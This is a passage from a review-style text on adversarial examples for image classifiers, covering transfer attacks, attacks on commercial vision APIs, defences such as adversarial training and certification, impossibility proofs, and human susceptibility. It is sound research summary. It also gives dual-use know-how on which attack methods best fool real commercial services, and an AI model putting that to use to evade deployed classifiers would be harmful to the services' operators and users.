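The most direct explanation is geometric. Demontis and colleagues treated the target's loss as roughly linear near the original input, as the fast gradient method does. If the attacker moves a Euclidean distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the transfer attack is as good as a white-box attack. If they are at right angles, it does nothing. In the earlier linear example, guessing 75% of the signs correctly corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, which is why it achieved half of the maximum shift.

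In the formula, the length of g measures how sensitive the target is to any well-aimed change, and the cosine measures how well aimed the surrogate's changes are. A success rate combines the two, so attacks made with a mediocre surrogate can still succeed against a sensitive target.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on 8s and 9s with six learning methods, each in a simpler and a more complex version. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits and did not query the targets. As predicted, attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. Within each method, the simpler version was both harder to fool and a better surrogate. A complex surrogate has a bumpier loss, and the attack tends to stop at a local optimum that exists only in that model. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on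 all of it. The advantage of simpler surrogates helps explain why logistic regression worked so well as a surrogate for Papernot and colleagues, although Demontis and colleagues caution against comparing complexity between different methods.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many directions lead to an error. They used the fact that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. If moving along the gradient would raise the loss five times as much as needed to cause an error, a cosine of 0.2 is enough, so there can be 25 such directions. Two models are more likely to share some of these directions when each model has many of them.

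For a pair of simple digit networks, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of those also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type normally used for images, 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only about 2 of those also fooled the target. The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions therefore comes from one easy pair. The allowed changes to the image were also large, equivalent to moving every pixel by about 0.18.

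The same paper measured how far apart different models' decision boundaries are. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate network's boundary was 1.64 away from a typical digit, and an ordinary target network's boundary was within 0.32 of that. For an adversarially trained target, the gap was 0.63. The attack could move a digit by 5, so it usually went past both boundaries. The gaps also fit the earlier finding that perturbations just large enough to fool the surrogate transfer poorly.

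An attacker may not even need a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues took images of 3s and 7s, averaged each class, and shifted every image in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. This left a faint trace of the other digit, but the correct label was still obvious. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The attack required only some labeled digits. However, few tasks have classes whose average images are so informative.

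These measurements show that models are similar but not why. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the similarity comes from the data. They call any number f(x) computed from an image x a feature, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. With labels y of +1 or −1, that means the average of y · f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label under the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust if an allowed perturbation can cancel or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards using both kinds, so a network relies on faint textures invisible to people as readily as it relies on ears or a tail. Two networks trained on similar data learn many of the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns fools both.

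Their main experiment supports this. They took ordinary photographs, picked a random wrong label for each, and added a small perturbation that made a standard network give that label. They then trained a new network on these images with the wrong labels. A person would see a dog labeled "cat" as a mistake, yet the new network was fairly accurate on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. Only the perturbations connected the training images to their labels, so the perturbations for "cat" must have contained patterns that help identify real cats.

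This explanation fits with the geometric one, since models that rely on the same patterns should have similar gradients. It has also held up better than the idea it replaces, Goodfellow's early proposal that networks come to resemble the same linear classifier. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* cites a finding that networks trained on ImageNet don't have similar weights. Shared features don't explain every adversarial example, though, because another researcher has built some that don't use them, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

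Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case in which transfer fails completely. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, on images of 3s and 7s. Adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image to have opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The sign of the two pixels' product now identified the digit, but only the quadratic model could use it. Small changes still fooled each model, but neither model's examples fooled the other. Both models had access to every pixel, unlike the two classifiers in the previous section, which each used half of an image.

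### Why several surrogates work better than one

In that last case, an attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models. Similarly, if the attacker doesn't know which patterns the target uses, an example that fools several different surrogates is more likely to fool the target than one that fools a single surrogate.

Averaging also reduces the effect of the surrogates' quirks. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a quirky part of length 2, with the shared part and the different models' quirks all at right angles to one another. A single surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's, so a transfer attack has a fifth of the effect of a white-box attack. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates keeps the shared part at 1 but shrinks the quirky part to 1, which raises the cosine to 0.32. With 16 surrogates it reaches 0.40.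 Adding more surrogates cannot raise it above 0.45, because their gradients contain none of the target's own quirks.

Using more surrogates takes more computation, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of methods that use one surrogate and look for a perturbation that works on many resized, padded or shifted copies of the image. Random resizing and padding makes examples transfer considerably better but work slightly less well against the surrogate itself, as one would expect if the method removes the part of the attack that is specific to that model.

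### Mismatched data and real vision services

Papernot and colleagues gave their attacker digits from the same collection as the target's. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied attackers who guess wrong about the target's training. They collected photographs for three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women) from two search engines, and trained 72 networks that differed in the source of the photographs, the balance between the two classes and the architecture. They ran about 13,000 tests of 13 attacks.

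Architecture had the clearest effect. When the surrogate and target had different architectures, most attacks almost never worked, even though the researchers considered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. All three architectures were image-recognition networks, which are more alike than a decision tree and logistic regression. Strong transfer between methods on MNIST is therefore a poor predictor of transfer on photographs. The best attack, which was designed to transfer, succeeded nearly every time on the men-or-women task in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions.

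Crude edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square, worked better than the gradient-based attacks in 24–30% of comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed. The black square was the most effective, but it can hide what the model is supposed to recognize.

When one class made up only 20% of the training images, it was easy to disguise its members as the larger class and very hard to do the reverse. This could help attackers disguise malicious software as legitimate software, since malicious software is usually much rarer in training data.

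Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested transfer attacks on image-labeling services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They trained surrogates on about 5,000 photographs of ten kinds of object and sent the services examples made in 180 different ways. They counted an attack as successful if the service no longer returned a correct label above a set confidence. The middle column below is an average over attack settings, which approximates the results of an attacker who picks a method at random.

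| Service | Average over attack settings | Selected random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The averages are far below the 2016 results, though a competent attacker would do better than average. The one-step fast gradient method was among the best choices and beat its many-step version. Attacks designed to find the smallest possible change did worst.

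For the right-hand column, Mao and colleagues moved every pixel in each image up or down by 0.1 at random, trying new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. Although these patterns used no gradients, they surprisingly beat the average attack on every service. Mao and colleagues concluded that the total size of the change matters more than the largest change to any one pixel. The result also suggests that some apparent transfer in such tests is ordinary sensitivity to noise.

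Their results complicate the advice to use a simple surrogate. In some tests, networks of medium depth worked better than both shallower and deeper ones, and in others depth made no clear difference, so an attacker can't just pick the smallest network. This doesn't quite contradict Demontis and colleagues, who varied complexity mainly by restricting how closely a model could fit its data.

Attacks designed for transfer have since done much better. *StyLess* (2023) used one surrogate, the common network ResNet-50, and changed the top label that Google's service gave for 85.2% of 1,000 photographs. An earlier method changed 75.6%. This test is looser than the one Mao and colleagues used, because a new top label isn't necessarily wrong.

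*S4ST* (2024) tried the harder task of making services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu return a particular wrong label. The chosen label or an agreed equivalent appeared among the results 69.6% of the time on average with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and 91.7% with several surrogates. Baidu's service never returned the chosen labels for unaltered photographs, so chance and existing errors can't explain the result there.

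## Learning methods that resist small changes

Most of the models attacked so far were trained in the ordinary way, only to give correct answers on unaltered inputs. Lipton thought nearly all learning algorithms were vulnerable, and Goodfellow's team had fooled every model it tried. Since then, some researchers have designed models to resist attack, and others have tried to prove that every model is vulnerable.

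### Why the question needs a budget and an accuracy requirement

A classifier that labels every image "dog" is useless, but no change to an image can alter its answer. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that such a classifier can even score well. If 95% of the images show dogs, its robust accuracy is 95%, however much an attacker may change each image. But no useful classifier is robust to changes of unlimited size.

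Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, give definitions that avoid both problems. The robustness radius ρ(f, x) is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. Only a constant classifier can have a large radius everywhere, since any other classifier has a boundary somewhere. They therefore count only inputs that actually occur, and require the label to be right as well:

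astuteness at r = the probability that f(x) = y and ρ(f, x) ≥ r.

Robust accuracy measured against known attacks can overestimate astuteness, because a stronger attack may still be found. Lipton's claim can then be tested by checking whether any method has high astuteness on a useful task when changes are kept small enough to preserve the input's meaning.

### Radial basis function networks

A linear model's score keeps growing as an input moves in the direction of the model's weight vector. The output of a radial basis function (RBF) unit instead depends on how close the input x is to a stored point μ. It is typically exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), where β sets how fast the output falls with distance. A network of RBF units therefore gives every class low confidence when the input is far from all the stored points.

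This explains the resistance that Goodfellow and colleagues reported. Their network's average confidence was only 1.2% on the altered digits it misclassified, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. But it correctly classified only 44.6% of digits altered by a one-step attack, and a stronger attack could lower that figure.

Low confidence is useful if the system can decline to answer. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) combined RBF units with deep networks and rejected inputs when confidence fell below a threshold. The networks resisted several attacks, with slightly worse classification. Relatively few adversarial examples transferred between these networks and ordinary ones. But Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that an attacker can still push inputs into the rejected region. That would suit a spammer, as Goodfellow had said, but it wouldn't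 help an intruder at a door that opens only for recognized faces.

A unit that responds only to inputs close to a stored example resists small changes but generalizes poorly. A digit shifted by a few pixels is far from the stored one when distance is measured pixel by pixel, so the unit stops responding. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper models of this type, and every one that was nonlinear enough to resist small changes had high error even on its training data.

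### Nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor classifier's boundary runs halfway between training examples with different labels, which makes the radius easy to calculate. Suppose the training set has a cat at a = (0, 0) and a dog at b = (6, 0), and the new input is a cat at x = (1, 2). The distance from x to the boundary is

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖) = (29 − 5) / 12 = 2.

If we add a second dog at (1, 5), the same formula gives a radius of (9 − 5) / (2 × 5.1), or 0.39. This one training example cuts the radius by four-fifths, but there is still no attack that can change the label with a move shorter than 0.39.

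More training data can make a nearest-neighbor classifier easier to fool. Wang and colleagues proved that if the classifier always uses the same number of neighbors, k, the smallest change that fools it on an ambiguous input shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. For example, some scrawled digits might be 1s nine times out of ten and 7s otherwise. With k = 3, the chance that three given neighbors are all 7s is one in 1,000. But a huge training set has thousands of separate groups of neighbors within a tiny distance of the input. Among 5,000 groups, the chance that at least one is all 7s is over 99%, and the attacker only has to move the input there. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high because few of them land in such spots by chance.

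Wang and colleagues proved that nearest neighbor becomes robust with enough data if the labels are never ambiguous. They also proved that k-nearest neighbors approaches the robustness of the ideal classifier, which always picks the most probable label, when k is large enough. However, k must grow roughly as √(d · n · log n) for n examples with d inputs each. For 50,000 digits of 784 pixels, that is about 20,600 neighbors before multiplying by a constant, or about four times the number of training examples of a typical digit.

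Their practical alternative is to prune the training set until any two examples with different labels are more than a distance r apart, while keeping examples whose neighbors clearly agree with their label. In the small example above, removing the second dog would restore the radius to 2.

Under standard attacks, the pruned classifier beat ordinary and adversarially trained nearest neighbor at every attack size on two tasks with few inputs: a synthetic two-dimensional problem and judging the age of abalone from seven measurements. On a third task, telling 1s from 7s, it was slightly less accurate than the others under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. The method works best when there are many examples relative to the number of inputs, so it is probably poorly suited to photographs, which have many pixels.

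### Tree ensembles

Combining many decision trees doesn't necessarily make up for the badly placed thresholds that make a single tree easy to fool. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) turned the search for an adversarial example into an optimization problem whose solution is provably the smallest change that fools the model, and applied it to 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s.

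The researchers' random forest and boosted trees (1,000 small trees whose outputs add up) had error rates of 0.20% and 0.25%, about the same as a neural network's, but were the easiest of seven models to fool. This was true by all four measures of size: the number of pixels changed, the total change, the Euclidean length of the change and the largest change to one pixel. A support vector machine with RBF similarity appeared hardest to fool, and its error rate was only 0.25%. Part of that gap may come from the search method, because the researchers had to use searches that could miss smaller changes for the support vector machine and the neural network.

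Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to do the most damage to the current model, and added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. They used more than 11 million altered images in total. The hardened model lost no accuracy, with an error rate of 0.20%. Fooling it now took more changed pixels than fooling any other model, but it was easier to fool than the original trees by the other three measures.

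Later methods take attacks into account while building each tree. In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) chose each split to minimize the loss after an attack. They reported that the resulting ensembles were accurate on three public datasets and nearly insensitive to attacks within a formal model of what the attacker can change.

Trees have one natural advantage because a change has no effect unless it crosses a threshold. A tree that compared every pixel of a handwritten digit with 0.5 would in effect round each one to black or white, so it would resist most of the changes that fooled the ordinary tree in the 2016 transfer experiments. A small modification can thus make a normally fragile method robust, at least when the data are this simple.

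### Adversarial training

For photographs, the most successful defense has been adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss J small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small after the worst allowed change:

minimize over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The training program attacks every batch of images using the current network, then adjusts the network to label the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack in 2014, but stronger attacks soon fooled networks trained that way. A typical version now takes ten small steps per image, so each round of training needs about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

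The public leaderboard RobustBench tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The attacks can usually change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (about 0.016) for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from RobustBench as of April 2026. The ImageNet figures are averages from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

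| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, leading adversarially trained network of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best robust accuracy | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, robust and ordinary networks combined | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10, network with a proof of robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 robust models | 73.12% | 46.69% |

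Adversarial training works, taking a network from getting every attacked image wrong to getting almost three-quarters right. These attacks have full access to the network, so an attacker without it should do no better. However, failing on about one image in four is still a high failure rate, and the best result dates from 2024.

How much accuracy a robust model loses on unaltered images depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. The record holder is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary network in the table, but nearly six points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small images, the average loss was 14.0 points among robust models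 with an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.94% on unaltered images, compared with 82.5% for the median published ordinary model.

To keep the record holder's loss of accuracy small, Bartoldson and colleagues used a great deal of computing and trained it on 300 million synthetic images. More modest networks do worse. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a mid-sized network using a recent method reached 86.36% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and just under 50% against the strongest attacks.

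Adding more computing power is unlikely to close the gap with human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from many training runs that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They also found that attacks changed some images so much that even people no longer thought the original labels fit, so part of the shortfall comes from allowing changes that large rather than from the networks.

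Robust accuracy can also fall when someone finds a better attack. One network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an attack tailored to it lowered its score to 73.10%. Four defenses from 2019 and 2020 were 89–94% accurate on unaltered images but at most 1.35% accurate under attack.

### Certified defenses

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a particular input, so it holds against any attack within that budget. For a linear model, the proof takes one line. In the first section's example, a change of at most ε per input can move the score of 0.8 by at most 50ε, so no change smaller than 0.016 per input can flip the label.

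Proving that a deep network resists small changes takes more work. One common method replaces each pixel with the range of values a small change could give it, then calculates the range of every later number in the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no change within the pixel ranges can alter the answer. The calculated ranges are usually too wide, because they combine extremes that can't all occur together. Training the network to keep them narrow makes its resistance easier to prove but lowers its accuracy.

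The certified network in the table provably withstands every change of 8/255 on 32.24% of the images, and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But it misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. RobustBench concentrates on defenses without proofs, so this 2020 network doesn't show the best that certification can do.

Another approach, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer, which supports a guarantee for larger networks. Pal and colleagues developed a different guarantee for data that lie near a few flat surfaces. On handwritten digits, each guarantee covered some changes that the other didn't.

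### Proofs that every classifier is vulnerable

After so many defenses failed, researchers asked whether any could succeed. Their proofs rely on the fact that random points in high-dimensional space tend to be much closer to a boundary that splits them evenly than to their center. For example, if points are drawn at random in 10,000 dimensions, with each coordinate from a bell curve of standard deviation 1, a typical point is about 100 from the center. Its distance from any flat boundary through the center is less than 1 on average, because that distance depends only on the point's position along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Boundaries of other shapes that split the points evenly are no farther from them on average.

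Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, applied this to images. They assumed that a smooth function g turns a random vector z with d coordinates into an image, so that moving z by 1 changes the image by at most L. If no class makes up more than half of the data, then for any classifier whatsoever, the share of images that a change of size η can push into another class is at least

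1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, that is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on d, because the images were scaled to a typical length of about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2 is about 20% of a typical image's length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000.

They used the theorem and an image generator with d = 100 to estimate that any CIFAR-10 classifier must have adversarial examples within 10% of the image's length for at least a quarter of the images. An adversarially trained network of the time already failed at 0.2%, far below that limit. The standard budget is also below the limit, since changing every value in a mid-gray image by 8/255 changes the image by about 6% of its length. The theorem therefore can't explain why the best networks still fail on a quarter of the images.

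Fawzi and colleagues also proved that if two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of the data, then under similar assumptions, a single change of size 2L fools both on at least 73% of the images. This supports Goodfellow's view that shared adversarial examples exist, but it doesn't show that an attacker with only one of the classifiers would find them.

Shafahi and colleagues dropped the generator and considered any images whose n pixels lie between 0 and 1. They assumed only a limit U on how densely a class can crowd into any part of that space, where U = 1 means that it is spread perfectly evenly. If the classifier gives a class no more than half of the space, then a random image from the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

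1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

When U = 1, a change of length 0.5 is enough for 93% of images. With 1,000 pixels, that is only 0.016 per pixel. But if each pixel in a class stays within nine-tenths of its range, the class fills only 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ of the space, so U is more than 10⁴⁵. The same guarantee then requires a change of length 4.1, or 0.13 per pixel.

The result is also weak for the budgets RobustBench uses. The formula stays the same when ε limits the largest change to any one pixel, but at ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number even when U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter version can give a stronger guarantee when there are many classes.

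### The assumption that decides the matter

Both proofs assume that the images in each class are spread widely through the space of possible images. Nearly every image is then close to the boundary between classes, and no training method can help. If the images are instead concentrated in small regions that are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

Shafahi and colleagues showed that the number of pixels does not by itself determine how robust a classifier can be. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the change allowed to the attacker grows in proportion to the image. They also compared classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial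 training, probably because photographs vary in many more ways than digits do. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how the size of a change is measured.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts nearly all of its probability into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This condition isn't sufficient, because two classes could concentrate in the same region. But if at most a share δ of each class's examples fall outside its own region, and at most a share γ lie within 2ε of another class's region, then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under every attack of size ε. With δ = 1% and γ = 2%, for example, that classifier's robust accuracy is at least 97%. Wang and colleagues'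 pruned nearest-neighbor method relies on a similar separation between classes.

Pal and colleagues constructed an example that the impossibility results don't cover. They placed one class in a small cap on a high-dimensional sphere, increasingly dense toward the middle, and spread the other evenly over the rest. The density has no upper limit, so Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, and a flat cut around the cap is a robust classifier. The cap has a radius of 0.1, and points in the first class are equally likely to be at any distance from its center up to that radius. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can therefore move only the outer tenth of that class across the cut. In high dimensions, almost none of the other class is close enough to be moved across it.

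The claim that every learning algorithm must be vulnerable, whatever the data, is false. It is harder to settle whether it holds for photographs at a particular budget. Pal and colleagues take people's ability to recognize altered images as evidence that natural images are concentrated, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how large a budget the data allow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) points out that their theorem gives no way to check whether a real dataset meets the condition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) likewise treats the theory as inconclusive even if images are concentrated, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

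Newer proofs also leave open whether every learning algorithm is vulnerable. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers networks with random weights, which training could change. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, studied classifiers that separate two concentric spheres and traced their vulnerability to their small remaining error on ordinary inputs. It concluded that similar results for real data would mean defenses need better generalization, not that defense is impossible.

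Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may be hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems where an ordinary classifier is easy to find and the data contain enough information to learn a robust one, but no efficient algorithm in the broad class that learns only from statistical averages of the data can find a robust one. Nobody has shown that recognizing photographs is such a problem. If it is, networks could keep failing on changes small enough for a robust classifier to withstand.

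## Whether people are fooled by the same images

Goodfellow argued in 2015 that if our brains made the same mistakes as networks, adversarial examples would transfer to us as optical illusions. That argument depends on what people would notice, and an experiment could find two very different effects. A person might confidently call an altered image of a cat a dog, as a network does, or might recognize the cat but lean slightly toward "dog" when neither available answer is clearly right.

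People would notice in everyday life if an image made them confidently wrong, but not if it only slightly biased their answers. Suppose a perturbation raises the chance of one answer from 50% to 52%. Over n choices, the percentage typically varies by about 50/√n points by chance, so it takes about 2,500 choices before the shift is twice the typical random variation.

### Brief glimpses

Goodfellow later helped test his own claim with Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018). In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, they treated the human visual system as the target of a transfer attack. They used ten image networks as surrogates and put a layer in front of each that blurs the image away from its center, as the eye does. They set ε = 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is eight times the usual budget for ImageNet and easy to see on a screen.

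Each of the 38 participants saw an image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the image as a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session.

Any added noise might cause errors in such a short glimpse, so the researchers also tested images with the perturbation turned upside down. Flipping it keeps the amount and texture of the noise but misaligns it with the picture. The normal perturbations succeeded 57–89% of the time against two networks that weren't used as surrogates, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' labels.

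People also made more mistakes with the normal perturbations. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on these images than on the flipped versions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which all seven researchers also worked on, appears to describe the same experiment and estimates the increase in errors at 4–9 percentage points.

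To test whether the perturbation caused errors only by hiding a telling detail, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed toward "dog" when the only buttons were "cat" and "dog". In this test, which used ε = 40, people chose the attack's target more than half the time in all three groups of images, so the perturbation pushed them toward a particular answer. The effect was statistically significant for quick answers but not for slow ones.

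The researchers reported that people with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. A later check with about 50 people and no time limit still found slightly more cat-and-dog errors with the normal perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that perturbations this large may work partly by covering important parts of the image.

Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why extra time helps. The brain has many feedback connections, which the surrogate networks lacked, and these may correct a mistaken first impression. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to images that an attacker can't find using networks without feedback. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first supports Goodfellow's view that people are a model of robustness.

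### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can tell which wrong label a network has chosen. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. Participants worked at their own pace, and in seven experiments they guessed the network's answer. Many of the pictures were the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. Others were altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with altered surfaces. None of these sets had a small limit on the change to each pixel. For example, the alterations to the digits covered up to 14% of the pixels.

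The paper mostly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people matched the network on average.

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
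| Fooling image: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling image: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Label: eight images of colored static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn object: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first column of percentages is easy to misread. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 images gets one match on average. The count included everyone with at least two matches and half of those with exactly one. Random guessing produces two or more matches 26% of the time and exactly one 37% of the time, so about 45% of people guessing at random would be counted. Of the 335 people analyzed in the two experiments with 48 labels, none agreed with the network on even half of the images.

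An average of 10% is still almost five times the chance rate. Dujmović and colleagues attributed this partly to a few images that depict the labeled object, such as one of a chain-link fence, and partly to people ruling out labels that obviously didn't fit.

They tested the second explanation on 200 people, using ten of the images. People chose from four labels, one of which was the network's. When the other three were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three also suited the picture, they chose it 28.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. For example, the network labeled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the suitable alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp. The researchers picked the suitable alternatives by eye, which made low agreement likely. But the network had the same alternatives among its 1,000 labels and was still more than 99%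 confident in its own choice, so it was using something in the image that people weren't.

Another of their experiments is closer to Goodfellow's argument, because it used images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. Any two of these networks agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the rival labels were plausible. An image can therefore transfer very well among networks without transferring to people.

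But these were fooling images, which have no correct answer for people to abandon. Neither paper tested the tiny changes that made adversarial examples famous. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but thought this might be due to the limits of our eyes rather than how we recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that many attacks use changes people can see, such as a different color or pose, and that people ignore these changes.

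Zhou and Firestone also pointed out that a cloud can resemble a dog without appearing to be one. A standard classifier must pick one of its labels, so its output can't show this difference, and most of these experiments gave people no way to express it either. People's agreement with the network shows that they noticed a resemblance, but it is weak evidence that they were fooled.

### Small biases without time pressure

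Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller changes affect people who can look for as long as they like. Each of their three main experiments had about 390 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. The maximum change to any pixel was 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0–255 scale. In one experiment, both pictures might show an omelet, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward a different wrong class. Participants chose which looked more like a cat.

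People chose the image the networks predicted about 55–57% of the time over all perturbation budgets combined, and 52% of the time at ε = 2. Their choices also depended on which class the question named, so they weren't just picking the more distorted image.

A network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations chose the predicted image 85.3% of the time at ε = 2. To compare this with people's choices, suppose the perturbation decides a share p of the choices and the rest are coin flips, so the predicted image is chosen 50% + p/2 of the time. Then p is 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

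This is probably the fairest comparison available between people and networks, because both faced transfer attacks. The network was far more affected.

People's average guesses shifted reliably in the experiments, but there was no sign that people often made confident mistakes, such as taking an omelet for a cat. When they had to name what a single altered image showed, they made relatively few errors even at ε = 16.

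People's responses to the images also match those of networks only weakly. Images that more strongly swayed a network not used to make them also tended to sway people more, but the correlations were only 0.13–0.29. In another experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from two kinds of network. They preferred those from the kind that relied somewhat more on shape, which also followed the edges in the picture more closely.

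Veerabadran and colleagues worry that small biases could matter if someone altered images seen by many people, for instance to make a politician look more trustworthy. They didn't test this, and a slight bias in which image people pick as more cat-like, when they have to choose one, is weak evidence that altered images could change votes.

### Perturbations made on robust networks

The surrogates in these experiments were mostly ordinary networks, and the results are very different when the surrogate has been adversarially trained. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

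The researchers limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 30. By the same measure, two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Each image had 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of length 30 spread evenly would change each value by 30/√150,528, or about 0.08. That is about 20 on the 0–255 scale, between the largest limit in the unhurried experiments and the limit used for brief glimpses.

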